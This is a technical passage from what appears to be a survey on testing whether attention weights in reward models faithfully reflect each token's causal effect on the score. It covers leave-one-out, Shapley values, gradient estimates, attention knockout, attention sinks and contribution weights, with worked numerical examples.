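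All of these edits can produce text unlike anything in the training data. A common objection is that one then can't tell whether the score changed because information was removed or because the input became strange. Hase and colleagues reject this objection because, for a given trained model, the removal unambiguously changed the output. They object instead that the output on unfamiliar text depends on accidents such as the random seed. For example, if a classifier is trained on single words, leave-one-out with a mask token compares its prediction for each word with its prediction for the mask token alone, which no training example influenced. The explanation therefore partly reflects the classifier's initial weights, although people expect it to reflect what the classifier learned from its data.

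Their remedy is to add inputs with most of the words removed to the training data, under the original labels. This made the classifiers much less sensitive to how words are removed and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. But keeping the original labels would teach a reward model something false, because a preferred response with 80% of its words missing is no longer a good response. Retraining also produces a different model, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the results of tests that retrain therefore don't apply to the deployed one. A precaution that doesn't require retraining is to measure every effect with two removal methods and trust only the tokens on which they agree.

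One can also substitute a plausible alternative. "It is Melbourne, not Sydney." is fluent, has the same length as the original, and differs from it in one fact. But the result depends on the alternative chosen. Replacing "Canberra" with "Melbourne" measures the difference in score between a correct answer and a wrong one, while replacing it with "Canberra City" measures almost nothing. If no alternative is the obvious choice, it makes sense to average over several and list them.

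When an edit is larger than a word, people tend to have a language model write it, and language models change more than they should. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite responses to measure how reward models respond to attributes such as length or sentiment. In one test, they asked it to change only whether a film review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the many typos in one review, so the review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 for reasons unrelated to the first letter. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to begin with a vowel again. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect from the first letter.

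The correction assumes that unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. Reber and colleagues also distinguish the effect of removing an attribute from responses that have it from the effect of adding it to responses that lack it, and find that the two can differ substantially. Likewise, for words, deleting an apology from responses that contain one may lower the score by a different amount than inserting one elsewhere would raise it.

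### Units for the effect

Like any difference between scores for the same prompt, $e_i$ measures a preference. Removing token $i$ from a preferred response $y_w$ lowers its score margin over another response $y_l$, $r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$, by exactly $e_i$, whatever $y_l$ is.

To compare models that score on different scales, one can divide the effects by $G$, the median score gap between preferred and rejected responses on held-out pairs.

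Dividing the change in score by the original response's score is wrong because a reward model's score has no meaningful zero. A fall from 0.01 to −0.49, for example, would count as a 5,000% loss. Such ratios can mislead even for log probabilities, which do have a meaningful zero. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) divides the change in an answer's log probability by its original size, and warns that the same absolute change then looks larger in a more confident model.

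Measuring small effects also requires numerical precision. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose representable numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. On a score of 10, an effect of 0.03 can disappear or double. Computing the reward head in 32 bits helps, but the layers below it still add rounding errors.

### When one token stands in for another

Leave-one-out can miss tokens that affect the score, whichever neutral token is used. Suppose a response loses 3 points if it contains error A, error B, or both. If it contains both, removing either one leaves the other, so the score doesn't change. Leave-one-out then gives each error an effect of 0, although together they lower the score by 3 points. An attention map that correctly highlighted both errors would fail a leave-one-out test.

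The measured effects can also add up to more than the actual loss. If the penalty of 3 applies only when errors A and B occur together, removing either one restores all 3 points. Each error then gets an effect of −3, and the effects sum to twice the actual loss.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with both cases by averaging. Start from a response with every token blanked out, restore the tokens one by one in some order, and record how much the score changes as each returns. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

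$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, $v(S)$ is the score when only the tokens in $S$ are visible, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$. In the first example, whichever error becomes visible again first lowers the score by 3 points and the other does not change it, so each has a Shapley value of −1.5.

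Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, work through a made-up reward model that gives "I like apples" a score of 2.1. They list the score for every combination of visible tokens:

| Visible tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
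| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

For "I", there are four possible sets of earlier tokens. Restoring it first adds 0.3. After "like" it adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, after "apples" 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1, and after both 2.1 − 1.7 = 0.4. The first and last cases each cover a third of the orders and the other two a sixth each, so

$$\phi_{\text{I}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.4) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.4) \approx 0.32$$

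The same calculation gives 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples". Two intermediate steps printed in the paper use numbers that don't match its table, but the final values are right. The three values sum to 2.1, the whole score. Leave-one-out uses only the last four rows of the table and gives 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, which sum to 2.4. Both methods rank the tokens in the same order, so in this example an attention ranking would either pass both tests or fail both.

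Shapley values, however, can't distinguish two errors that duplicate each other from two that matter only in combination. In the example where the penalty requires both errors, adding back the first error doesn't change the score and adding back the second lowers it by 3, so each gets −1.5, as it does when the errors duplicate each other. Leave-one-out gives each error 0 when they duplicate each other and −3 when the penalty requires both. Computing both measures for a few responses is worthwhile, since a large difference between them is a sign that tokens interact.

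*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward model's score among the parts of a response, and sets the value of the empty response to 0 by definition. But a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If the constant in the reward head is lowered by 3 and the empty value stays at 0, each token in the three-token example loses 1 point, and the value of "I" falls from 0.32 to −0.68. Using the model's actual score for the blanked-out response avoids this problem. The Shapley values then sum to the difference between the scores of the full and blank responses.

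Exact Shapley values require $2^n$ runs, which is infeasible for more than about 20 tokens. An alternative is to average over a random sample of orders. Cao and colleagues reduce the number of parts by using phrases or sentences instead of tokens, and they approximate Shapley values with Owen values, which consider only orders that keep the members of a group together. Koo and colleagues also use Owen values and claim that they are provably the same as Shapley values, but their own table provides a counterexample. Grouping "I" with "like" leaves four of the six orders, and averaging over those gives 0.30, 0.60 and 1.20, which differ slightly from the Shapley values. The size of the difference depends on the grouping.

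More seriously, Shapley values worsen the unfamiliar-text problem. Leave-one-out blanks only one token, but the Shapley formula gives every size of $S$ the same total weight, so on average about half of the response is missing. The result therefore depends on how the reward model scores texts such as "I ___ apples" with dozens of gaps. Cao and colleagues fill the gaps with blank spaces but say that, ideally, the language model being trained would write the missing parts. For most responses, leave-one-out is the better default, and Shapley values are better reserved for short responses or a few phrases that may duplicate each other.

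### An estimate from one backward pass

Wu and colleagues avoid the separate run for each token by using the gradient. Let $\mathbf{e}_j$ be the embedding of token $j$ and $\mathbf{e}_\varnothing$ that of the neutral token. The change in score from replacing one with the other is approximately

$$I_j \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_j} r \cdot (\mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{e}_\varnothing)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_j} r$ gives the slope of the score with respect to each number in the embedding, and the bracket is the vector from the neutral token's embedding to the real token's. One backward pass computes the gradients for all tokens, so estimating every token's effect takes one forward and one backward pass, while computing the exact effects takes one forward pass per token.

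The formula assumes that the slope stays constant from the token to its replacement. This is a strong assumption, because the two embeddings can be far apart and the network between them and the score is highly nonlinear. Suppose the score depends on a token through $3\tanh(2z)$, where $z$ is 1 for the token and 0 for the neutral one. Replacing the token lowers the score by 2.89, but the estimate is only 0.42, which is the slope at $z = 1$, where the curve is nearly flat. If the score depended on $z^2$ instead, the true effect would be 1 and the estimate 2. Underestimates are more worrying, because a token that has pushed the model close to some internal limit may get a small gradient even if it is the most important in the response. Wu and colleagues add that the estimate may be less reliable when the neutral embedding is an artificial vector that did not occur in training.

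A common fix is integrated gradients, which averages the slope at many points between the neutral embedding and the real one. It needs many more passes, and it did badly in experiments by Hase and colleagues. On a dataset of sentence pairs, removing the words it ranked highest lowered a BERT classifier's confidence by 34 points on average. The drop was 82 points for LIME, which fits a small linear model to the outputs for many partly masked copies of the text.

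Even a perfect gradient estimate would have the same limitation as leave-one-out, since it approximates the effect of replacing one token while the rest stay in place. Its accuracy on a particular reward model is easy to check by computing the exact effect for 20 random tokens in each of 50 responses, about 1,000 runs in all, and correlating the results with the estimates. If the correlation is poor, agreement between attention and the gradient estimate isn't worth reporting.

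### Removing a token and blocking attention to it

Every method so far has considered a text without the token. A different experiment leaves the text unchanged and stops one position from attending to another. This can give the opposite result from removing the token, though the two are easily confused.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) block attention between chosen pairs of positions, a method they call attention knockout. They add −∞ to the pair's query-key product in every head, so the softmax gives it a weight of 0. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 sentences each that the model had completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They stopped the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in a window of 9 of GPT-2's 48 layers or 5 of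 GPT-J's 28. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right word by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words lowered it by 35 to 45%, and did so in earlier layers. Deleting words could not have revealed this difference between layers. Geva and colleagues note that the method tests where information travels, not where the model stores it.

How much a knockout blocks depends on which positions it covers. *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, blocks attention to a distracting image from three progressively larger sets of positions: the position that produces the answer, all text after the images, and every position outside the distracting image. For "Sydney" in the example response, the narrowest version would stop only the scoring position from attending to it. The full stop could still attend to "Sydney" in layer 5, and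 the scoring position could pick up the information from the full stop in layer 20. Blocking attention to "Sydney" from every later position in every layer prevents any information about it from reaching the score. This is equivalent to removing "Sydney" with the attention-mask method that did well in the comparison by Hase and colleagues.

If removing a token changes the score a lot, but blocking only the scoring position's attention to it changes the score little, the token influenced the score through other positions. A heat map of the scoring position's attention would not show this influence. An attention sink is likely to show the reverse pattern. Replacing the first token with another may barely change the score, while blocking attention to it inflates all the other weights, as removing it did in the tests above.

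Blocking a token before the softmax causes the same rescaling, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes about its own knockouts. The alternative is to set the token's weight to zero after the softmax and leave the other weights unchanged. In the toy reward model, removing the second token and rescaling raised the score by 0.26, and blocking it before the softmax does the same. Setting its weight of 0.3 to zero after the softmax lowers the score by 0.3, because its $c$ is 1. Both results are valid. The first compares the token with the tokens that take over its weight. The second compares it with having nothing in its place, but leaves weights that sum to 0.7, which the model has never produced.

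The choice of layers also matters. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocks attention in two successive layers because information can bypass a block in just one. However, blocking more layers does more damage of every kind, including damage unrelated to the token. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore blocks other connections in the same layers as a control, because a knockout changes the computation and not the input. *Cultural Binding Heads* tests whether particular heads link a cultural identity to an associated item. As controls, it blocks the same heads' attention between the item and an unrelated identity, and repeats the original knockout 100 times with random heads. Knockouts in a reward model need the same kind of control, such as blocking a random token with a similar attention weight in the same layers.

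The right experiment depends on what the heat map is supposed to show. Blocking a particular head's attention to "Sydney" tests the claim that the head takes information from that word. Testing whether "Sydney" lowered the score requires removing the word from the text.

### Comparing attention with the measured effects

A reward model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 attention rankings for every response, and the best of them will agree fairly well with almost any other ranking of the tokens. Researchers should therefore either fix the layer and the way of combining heads in advance, or choose them on one half of the responses and report the agreement on the other half. They should also leave out the chat template tokens and the end marker, which are the same in every response and often get so much weight that they dominate the result.

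For each response, one can then correlate the attention weights $\alpha_i$ with the sizes of the effects $|e_i|$, using Kendall's τ as Jain and Wallace did. Repeating this with the signed effects $e_i$ is also informative. For example, three tokens might have attention weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and effects of +2, −1.5 and +0.1. The unsigned ranking matches attention perfectly (τ = 1), but the signed ranking puts the second token last and τ falls to 1/3. If attention correlates more strongly with the signed effects than with the unsigned ones over many responses, the model attends mostly to tokens that raise the score, and flaws will tend not to stand out in the heat map.

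The same distinction applies to averages over many responses. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which studies a classifier that detects dementia from speech transcripts, reports both the mean signed effect and the mean absolute effect of each word. A word that adds 1 point in half of the responses and subtracts 1 in the other half has a mean signed effect of 0 and a mean absolute effect of 1. "Sorry" might well behave like this in a reward model, raising the score after a complaint and lowering it after a simple question.

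Correlation counts every pair of tokens equally, including pairs in which neither token matters. A deletion curve, which records the score as tokens are removed from highest attention to lowest, puts more emphasis on the top of the ranking. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) removes tokens in steps of 5% of the text's length. It deletes the words from the input instead of only setting their attention weights to zero, because the ranking is supposed to be of words.

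DeYoung and colleagues (2020), whose definitions *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) restates, condensed this idea into two numbers for classifiers. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the top tokens, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else. For a reward model, with $T_k$ the $k$ highest-ranked tokens, one can write

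$$\text{Comp}_k = \frac{|r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\setminus T_k})|}{G}, \qquad \text{Suff}_k = \frac{|r(x, y) - r(x, T_k)|}{G}$$

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In the three-token example at $k = 1$, before dividing by $G$, ranking "apples" first gives a comprehensiveness of 1.2 and a sufficiency of 0.9, while ranking "I" first gives 0.4 and 1.8. Researchers usually average over several values of $k$. Hase and colleagues select 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words, and Sun allows every explanation method to change the same number of tokens.

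The formulas were designed for evidence that points in one direction, but tokens can raise or lower a reward model's score. If the top two tokens are a merit worth +2 and a flaw worth −2, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a ranking that correctly put them first gets a comprehensiveness of 0. Plotting the score after each single removal reveals the cancellation. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) also objects that both measures treat all removed tokens alike, however unequal their weights. Its alternative hides a random part of each token's vector in proportion to the token's importance. This uses the weights, although reward models aren't trained on partly hidden vectors either.

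None of these numbers means much alone. When Hase and colleagues retrained their classifiers on texts with missing words, the comprehensiveness of the best explanations from a random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 on a set of yes-or-no questions. They conclude that high values are easier to reach on unfamiliar inputs, which can easily push a classifier's output to either extreme. Attention should therefore be compared with other rankings on the same responses, using the same removal method. Leave-one-out with a padding token will do well on a deletion curve that also uses padding tokens, so a fair comparison should include a curve drawn with a second removal method.

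Any ranking of tokens should at least beat a random order. This is a weak test, since attention passed it in Serrano and Smith's experiments. Hase and colleagues used a much harder baseline. They tried up to about 1,000 random sets of words per text and kept the best, which beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Comparing a ranking with this search shows how far the ranking falls short of what is possible, though the search has an advantage because it selects sets using the same measure by which the methods are judged.

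Uniform weights are a useful control if the heat map combines attention with something else, such as the size of the value vectors. This control sets every attention weight to the same number and recomputes the map. If the new map agrees with the causal effects as well as the original did, the attention weights contributed nothing to that agreement. If the map shows only attention weights, uniform weights produce no ranking, so the control reduces to a random order.

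Position is the control that people are most likely to forget. Attention often favours the first and most recent tokens, and causal effects may also depend on position, for instance if the answer usually comes at the start. The two rankings can then agree even if attention reflects nothing about the words. Koo and colleagues found that nearly all of their methods for dividing up a reward gave weight to the final token, whatever the method measured. To test for this, researchers can rank the tokens by distance from the end, and separately by the average attention at each position over other responses, then check how much better the actual attention weights match the causal effects. Gradients belong in the comparison too, because if they agree better with the exact effects, there is no reason to use attention for this purpose.

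Training one model with attention-based token rewards and another with causal ones doesn't show which rewards describe the reward model correctly, because the more accurate rewards may not be the ones that help training most. The results so far are also mixed. Cao and colleagues report faster learning and higher rewards with Shapley values on three tasks. Koo and colleagues compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. Shapley values had the higher win rate on one dataset (54.0%, compared with 51.4% for attention), but attention had the higher win rate on another (61.4%, compared with 53.8% for Shapley values). Wu and colleagues got better results after discarding the signs of the effects (53.8% compared with 52.6%), even though a correct description of a token's effect includes its sign.

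The last choice is the number of responses. Tokens in the same response are not independent, so 200 tokens from one response count as one observation. If τ varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% interval around the average is about ±0.10 for 25 responses, ±0.05 for 100 and ±0.025 for 400. When attention is compared with a control, taking the difference within each response and then averaging usually gives a narrower interval. If several responses share a prompt, the interval should come from resampling whole prompts. Hase and colleagues used 500 texts per dataset and ten training seeds, and resampled both. With 400 responses of 179 tokens, leave-one-out takes 72,000 runs of the reward model, and the gradient estimate takes 400 forward and 400 backward passes.

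## Reading attention at the token where the score is computed

Comparing attention with measured effects requires a rule that turns a reward model's thousands of attention weights into one number per token. The simplest rule keeps only the weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ that the scoring position $t$ gives to each position $j$, because the reward head uses only the vector at $t$. In the last layer, the discarded weights can't affect the score because they change only vectors that the reward head doesn't use, but in earlier layers they can, because later layers can carry information from other positions to $t$.

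The rule does not specify which layer to use, how to combine its heads, or whether to rescale the weights on the response to sum to one.

### Layers and heads

A last-layer attention map shows only what that layer adds. The last layer is usually chosen because only its MLP, the final normalisation and the reward head come after its attention. But if the scoring position already received the information about "Canberra" in layer 20, the last layer need not attend to that word again, and the map will be pale there even though the word decided the score. The scoring position can also attend to itself, and by the last layer its vector holds most of what the model has gathered about the response. A weight of 0.4 on the end marker may therefore reflect information from the whole text, but a heat map of the response leaves that weight out.

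One can check how much a layer matters by computing $w_r \cdot \text{attn}_\ell$ for both responses in a pair and taking the difference. If the last layer's attention directly accounts for 0.1 points of a 5-point gap, even a perfect map of that attention explains only 2% of the gap. Nadaf's library includes a "Reward Lens", which applies the reward head to intermediate layers' vectors to show at what depth the score forms.

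The last layer may also produce better-looking maps for a reason unrelated to reward. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) excludes the first three of GPT-2's 12 layers and the last one from its analysis because earlier work had found weaker attention sinks there. If reward models share this pattern, a last-layer map will have more weight on real words than a map from the layer below, whether or not those words matter more.

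Averaging over heads treats every head as equally informative, which can make the resulting map misleading. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave the language model Phi-3.5-mini an account of an American football game and asked for the length of one kicker's shortest field goal. A head in layer 19 attended to the three distances that the answer mentioned, while one head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. The average over all heads and layers gave its highest weight to a seemingly arbitrary token.

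Averaging attention weights across heads also hides cases where the heads' contributions cancel. Suppose two heads each put a weight of 0.3 on "Sydney", and the word raises the score by 0.4 points through one head and lowers it by 0.4 through the other. The average weight is 0.3, but the word's total direct contribution is zero.

### Why the first token gets so much weight

A head's softmax weights are never exactly zero and must sum to one, so a head whose queries match insults still assigns all of its weight in a polite text. If the text has 200 tokens and every scaled query-key product is 0, each token gets a weight of 0.005, and the head adds the average of 200 unrelated value vectors to the scoring position. A product of 10 at the first token prevents this by giving that token a weight of 0.99 and leaving 0.01 for the other 199. If one of those 199 is an insult with a product of 12,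 the insult gets 0.88 and the first token drops to 0.12.

This arrangement works only if the first token's value vector is small, because the head would otherwise write that vector into the residual stream whenever it found no insult. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, measured the value vectors of several language models and found that the first token's was close to zero in length compared with those of later tokens. They also tracked models through training and found signs that the value vector shrinks before the sink forms, though they allow that the two may develop together.

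The attention sink at the first position depends little on which word is there. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that later tokens gave the first position an average weight of 0.563. Setting the first token's embedding to zero left this at 0.561, while replacing its positional encoding with that of the second position cut it to 0.017. Llama models encode position differently, by rotating queries and keys. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) found that changing the rotation of the first token's key didn't weaken the sink much in any of five models. They attribute the sink to the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself, so attention there passes on a single value vector. When they forced the 16th token of a text to attend only to itself, the share of heads that gave it an average weight above 0.3 rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B.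 The share also rose in the other four models, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B.

The causal mask has another consequence for reward models. Since the start token can't take in anything that follows it, its vector in each layer is the same for every prompt and every response. Its value vector cannot distinguish a good response from a bad one. The weight on it can, because that weight determines how much is left for the other tokens. Fu and colleagues write this out. With position 0 as the sink and $v_0 \approx 0$, a head's output is approximately

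$$W_O \sum_{j} \alpha_{t,j} v_j \approx (1 - \alpha_{t,0})\, W_O \sum_{j \geq 1} \tilde{\alpha}_{t,j} v_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{t,j} = \frac{\alpha_{t,j}}{1 - \alpha_{t,0}}$$

The factor $1 - \alpha_{t,0}$ scales the contribution of tokens other than token 0. In the example above, it is 0.01 for the polite text and 0.88 for the insulting one.

Some newer architectures can reduce a head's output without a sink token. According to Fu and colleagues, GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one, and Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a separate gate. In a reward model built on Qwen3-Next, a heat map that omits the gate could show strong attention in a head whose gated output is close to zero.

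### Are sink-heavy heads idle?

If a head with a weight of 0.95 on the start token adds almost nothing, removing it should do no harm. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three language models by removing one head at a time and measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy stayed close to the original when the removed head had a high average weight on the start token. Removing a head with low weight had more variable effects and sometimes clearly reduced accuracy.

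They then removed many heads together, starting with those that put the most weight on the start token. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 | 0.641 | 10.21 | 11.27 |
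| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 | 0.643 | 17.31 | 19.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 | 0.694 | 10.18 | 13.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 | 0.631 | 7.71 | 20.55 |

The smaller cuts did little damage. The result is less reassuring for Llama-3.1-8B, which Skywork's developers turned into a reward model. Its perplexity more than doubled, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.524. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when the model switches answers. A head could shift a reward score by a few tenths of a point, enough to reverse a close comparison, and still appear to have no effect in this kind of test.

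Fu and colleagues kept the heads but set the first token's value vector to zero. When they did this in every head of Qwen3-8B, average performance on nine benchmarks fell from 70.36 to 64.10, and MMLU fell from 75.42 to 50.27. They call the loss negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the drop on MMLU. When they changed only the heads with an average attention weight above 0.75 on the first token, the benchmark average barely changed, at 70.38. The first token's value vector seems dispensable in those heads, at least for these benchmarks, but not in the rest.

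Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, go further and argue that sinks actively suppress information. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector points slightly against those of the other tokens (average cosine similarity about −0.2), while the others point slightly the same way as each other (about +0.2). Many small weights on irrelevant tokens can therefore add up to a drift in one direction, which the sink partly cancels. Shrinking the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 steadily raised perplexity. This conflicts less with the Qwen result than it seems to, because the experiment changed all the heads in those layers and perplexity registers smaller changes than benchmark accuracy does.

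Other studies also give reasons not to dismiss a head because of its sink. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing heads with similarly high sink weights improved performance in some cases and worsened it in others. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads in the Pythia language models by how much removing them changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads were sinks, especially early in training. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads and found that, on average, more than 12% of heads were inactive. Head outputs identified them better than attention weights did.

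In a reward model, a head directly adds $w_r \cdot W_O \sum_j \alpha_{t,j} v_j$ to the score, so this is the obvious output to examine. If this contribution barely varies between responses, the head can't directly explain their difference in score, wherever it attends.

Sinks can also form at other tokens. Fu and colleagues mention punctuation marks, which often attract high weights but may also collect information from the words before them. A weight of 0.3 on a full stop could be surplus attention, or it could carry information from the whole sentence. They suggest identifying a sink by a high weight together with a small value vector, which is easy to check in a reward model.

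### Rescaling the weights over the response

When an attention map puts 0.7 of its weight on the start token, every word of the response looks pale. Dropping everything outside the response and rescaling the rest to sum to one makes the words easier to see. Within one head, this doesn't change the order of the response tokens, so a rank correlation for that head stays the same. But rescaling each head before combining them can change the order in the combined map.

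Suppose one head is nearly switched off, with 0.98 of its weight on the start token, and another is active.

| Token | Nearly idle head | Active head | Average of raw weights, then rescaled | Each head rescaled, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.980 | 0.20 | – | – |
| "Canberra" | 0.004 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| "Sydney" | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Rescaling each head before averaging multiplies the nearly idle head's weights by 50 and the active head's by 1.25. The two heads then count equally, and the clear preference for "Canberra" disappears. Averaging first, as Chan and colleagues did, avoids this. But in a raw average, each head still counts in proportion to the attention it puts on the response, which may not match how much it affects the score.

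Rescaling also distorts comparisons between responses. A head may put 0.01 of its weight on a polite response and 0.88 on an insulting one, but after rescaling both maps sum to one and look equally intense. This hides the difference in total weight, which is the most informative part of the head's attention in this case.

Rescaling also hides attention to the prompt. A head that helps to determine whether the response answers the question might put half of its weight on the question. Dropping that half makes the head look as if it attended only to the response. A rescaled map should therefore be accompanied by the weights on the start token, the prompt, the template tokens and the scoring position before rescaling.

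### The sign and size that a weight leaves out

Suppose the layer, head and rescaling are all beyond reproach. The weight is still only one of the factors that determine what a token adds to the score. To find the others, hold the final normalisation fixed, as in the decomposition of the score by layers, and take a single head in the last layer. It adds the vector $W_O \sum_j \alpha_{t,j} v_j$ to the scoring position. The reward head multiplies this by $w_r$, and since both operations are linear, the product splits by position:

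$$w_r \cdot W_O \sum_j \alpha_{t,j} v_j = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\, c_j, \qquad c_j = w_r \cdot W_O v_j$$

This formula is the same as the toy reward model's, but here it gives the direct contribution of one head in a real model. $c_j$ is the reward that position $j$ carries through this head. It can be positive or negative and has no fixed limits, whereas $\alpha_{t,j}$ lies between 0 and 1.

A head attending to four tokens shows how far the two can diverge.

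| Token | Attention weight | Reward carried | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.60 | 0.05 | +0.03 |
| "the" | 0.20 | 0.1 | +0.02 |
| A correct claim | 0.12 | 5 | +0.60 |
| A false date | 0.08 | −10 | −0.80 |

The contributions sum to −0.15, so the head slightly lowers the score. The false date has the smallest weight and the largest contribution. To compare the two rankings, one can use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on the difference $d$ between each token's two ranks. By weight the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, and by absolute contribution they are 3, 4, 2, 1, so

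$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(4 + 4 + 1 + 9)}{4 \times 15} = -0.8$$

Kendall's τ is −0.67, since five of the six pairs are in the opposite order. Dropping the start token and rescaling the other weights lowers τ to −1. The weights become 0.50 for "the", 0.30 for the correct claim and 0.20 for the false date, which exactly reverses the order of the contributions. We should not expect weights in real heads to match contributions this poorly as a rule, but nothing in the way a head computes its weights prevents it.

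A token's contribution also differs from the effect of blocking attention to it, because blocking rescales the other weights. The start token contributes 0.03, but blocking it before the softmax changes the head's total from −0.15 to −0.45.

Contributions have a zero-point problem much like the score's. Suppose every $c_j$ rises by 1. The weights sum to one, so the head's total rises by 1 for every response and no preference changes. But the four contributions become +0.63, +0.22, +0.72 and −0.72, which makes the start token look almost as important as the false date. A larger constant makes the contributions more nearly proportional to the attention weights. Such a constant can arise in practice because some models, including GPT-2, add the same learned bias to every value vector.

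A sensible remedy is to measure each token relative to the start token, using $\alpha_{t,j}(c_j - c_0)$. This is how much the head's total would fall if the weight on $j$ moved to the start token, and any constant shared by all the values cancels out. The start token is a good reference point because its value vector is the same for every response. In the example, the correction is tiny because $c_0$ is only 0.05. It changes the false date's contribution from −0.80 to −0.804.

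Even corrected contributions leave out part of a token's effect. The formula ignores how the last layer's MLP, which comes after the attention, responds to what the attention adds. It also treats the final normalisation as fixed, although removing a token's contribution can change it. If the removal made the final vector 5% smaller, the normalisation would enlarge everything that remained by about 5%. Where the remaining contributions sum to 8 points, that adds 0.4 points to the score, half the size of the false date's own contribution.

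The formula also holds for heads in earlier layers, but the earlier the layer, the less useful it is. A head in layer 5 may write in a direction orthogonal to $w_r$ and so contribute nothing directly, even though later layers convert what it wrote into several points of reward. Because the layers below have already mixed information across tokens, the −10 at the false date might depend on the word before the date.

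In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share their value vectors, but each head has its own part of $W_O$. A token can therefore raise the score through one head and lower it through another in the same group.

### Value-weighted attention and contribution weights

Most research on this problem concerns ordinary language models, which have no single reward direction. The simplest correction is value-weighted attention, $\alpha_{t,j} \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. This gives most attention sinks a lower score, but it doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the output. It also counts a vector's full length even if the vector points in a direction that doesn't affect the output.

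The contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone also take direction into account. Let $o$ be the whole output of an attention layer at one position, summed over heads. The contribution weight of token $j$ through a given head is

$$\hat{c}_j = \frac{o \cdot \alpha_j W_O v_j}{\lVert o \rVert^2} = \alpha_j \cdot \frac{\lVert W_O v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, W_O v_j)$$

Each token's value in a head is the product of the attention weight, the relative length of the token's vector, and that vector's alignment with the layer's output. The value is negative when the vector points against the output, and the values sum to one over all heads and tokens.

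To see which factor matters most, they tried to predict contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B from parts of the formula. Attention alone explained 5.5% of the variance over all tokens, and 44.9% once they left out the first token. For those later tokens, multiplying attention by length raised the figure to 57.9%, while multiplying it by alignment raised it to 83.4%. Direction therefore matters more than length here, which counts against stopping at value-weighted attention. The first token got 0.708 of the attention but only 0.142 of the contribution. (The paper prints the same pair of numbers for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, so one row may be a copying error. For the 1-billion-parameter model they are 0.632 and 0.243.)

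The removal tests provide more evidence about faithfulness than these figures, which compare attention with another formula. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in each layer by their average importance to all later positions, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and measured the change in perplexity. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on school mathematics problems and educational web pages.

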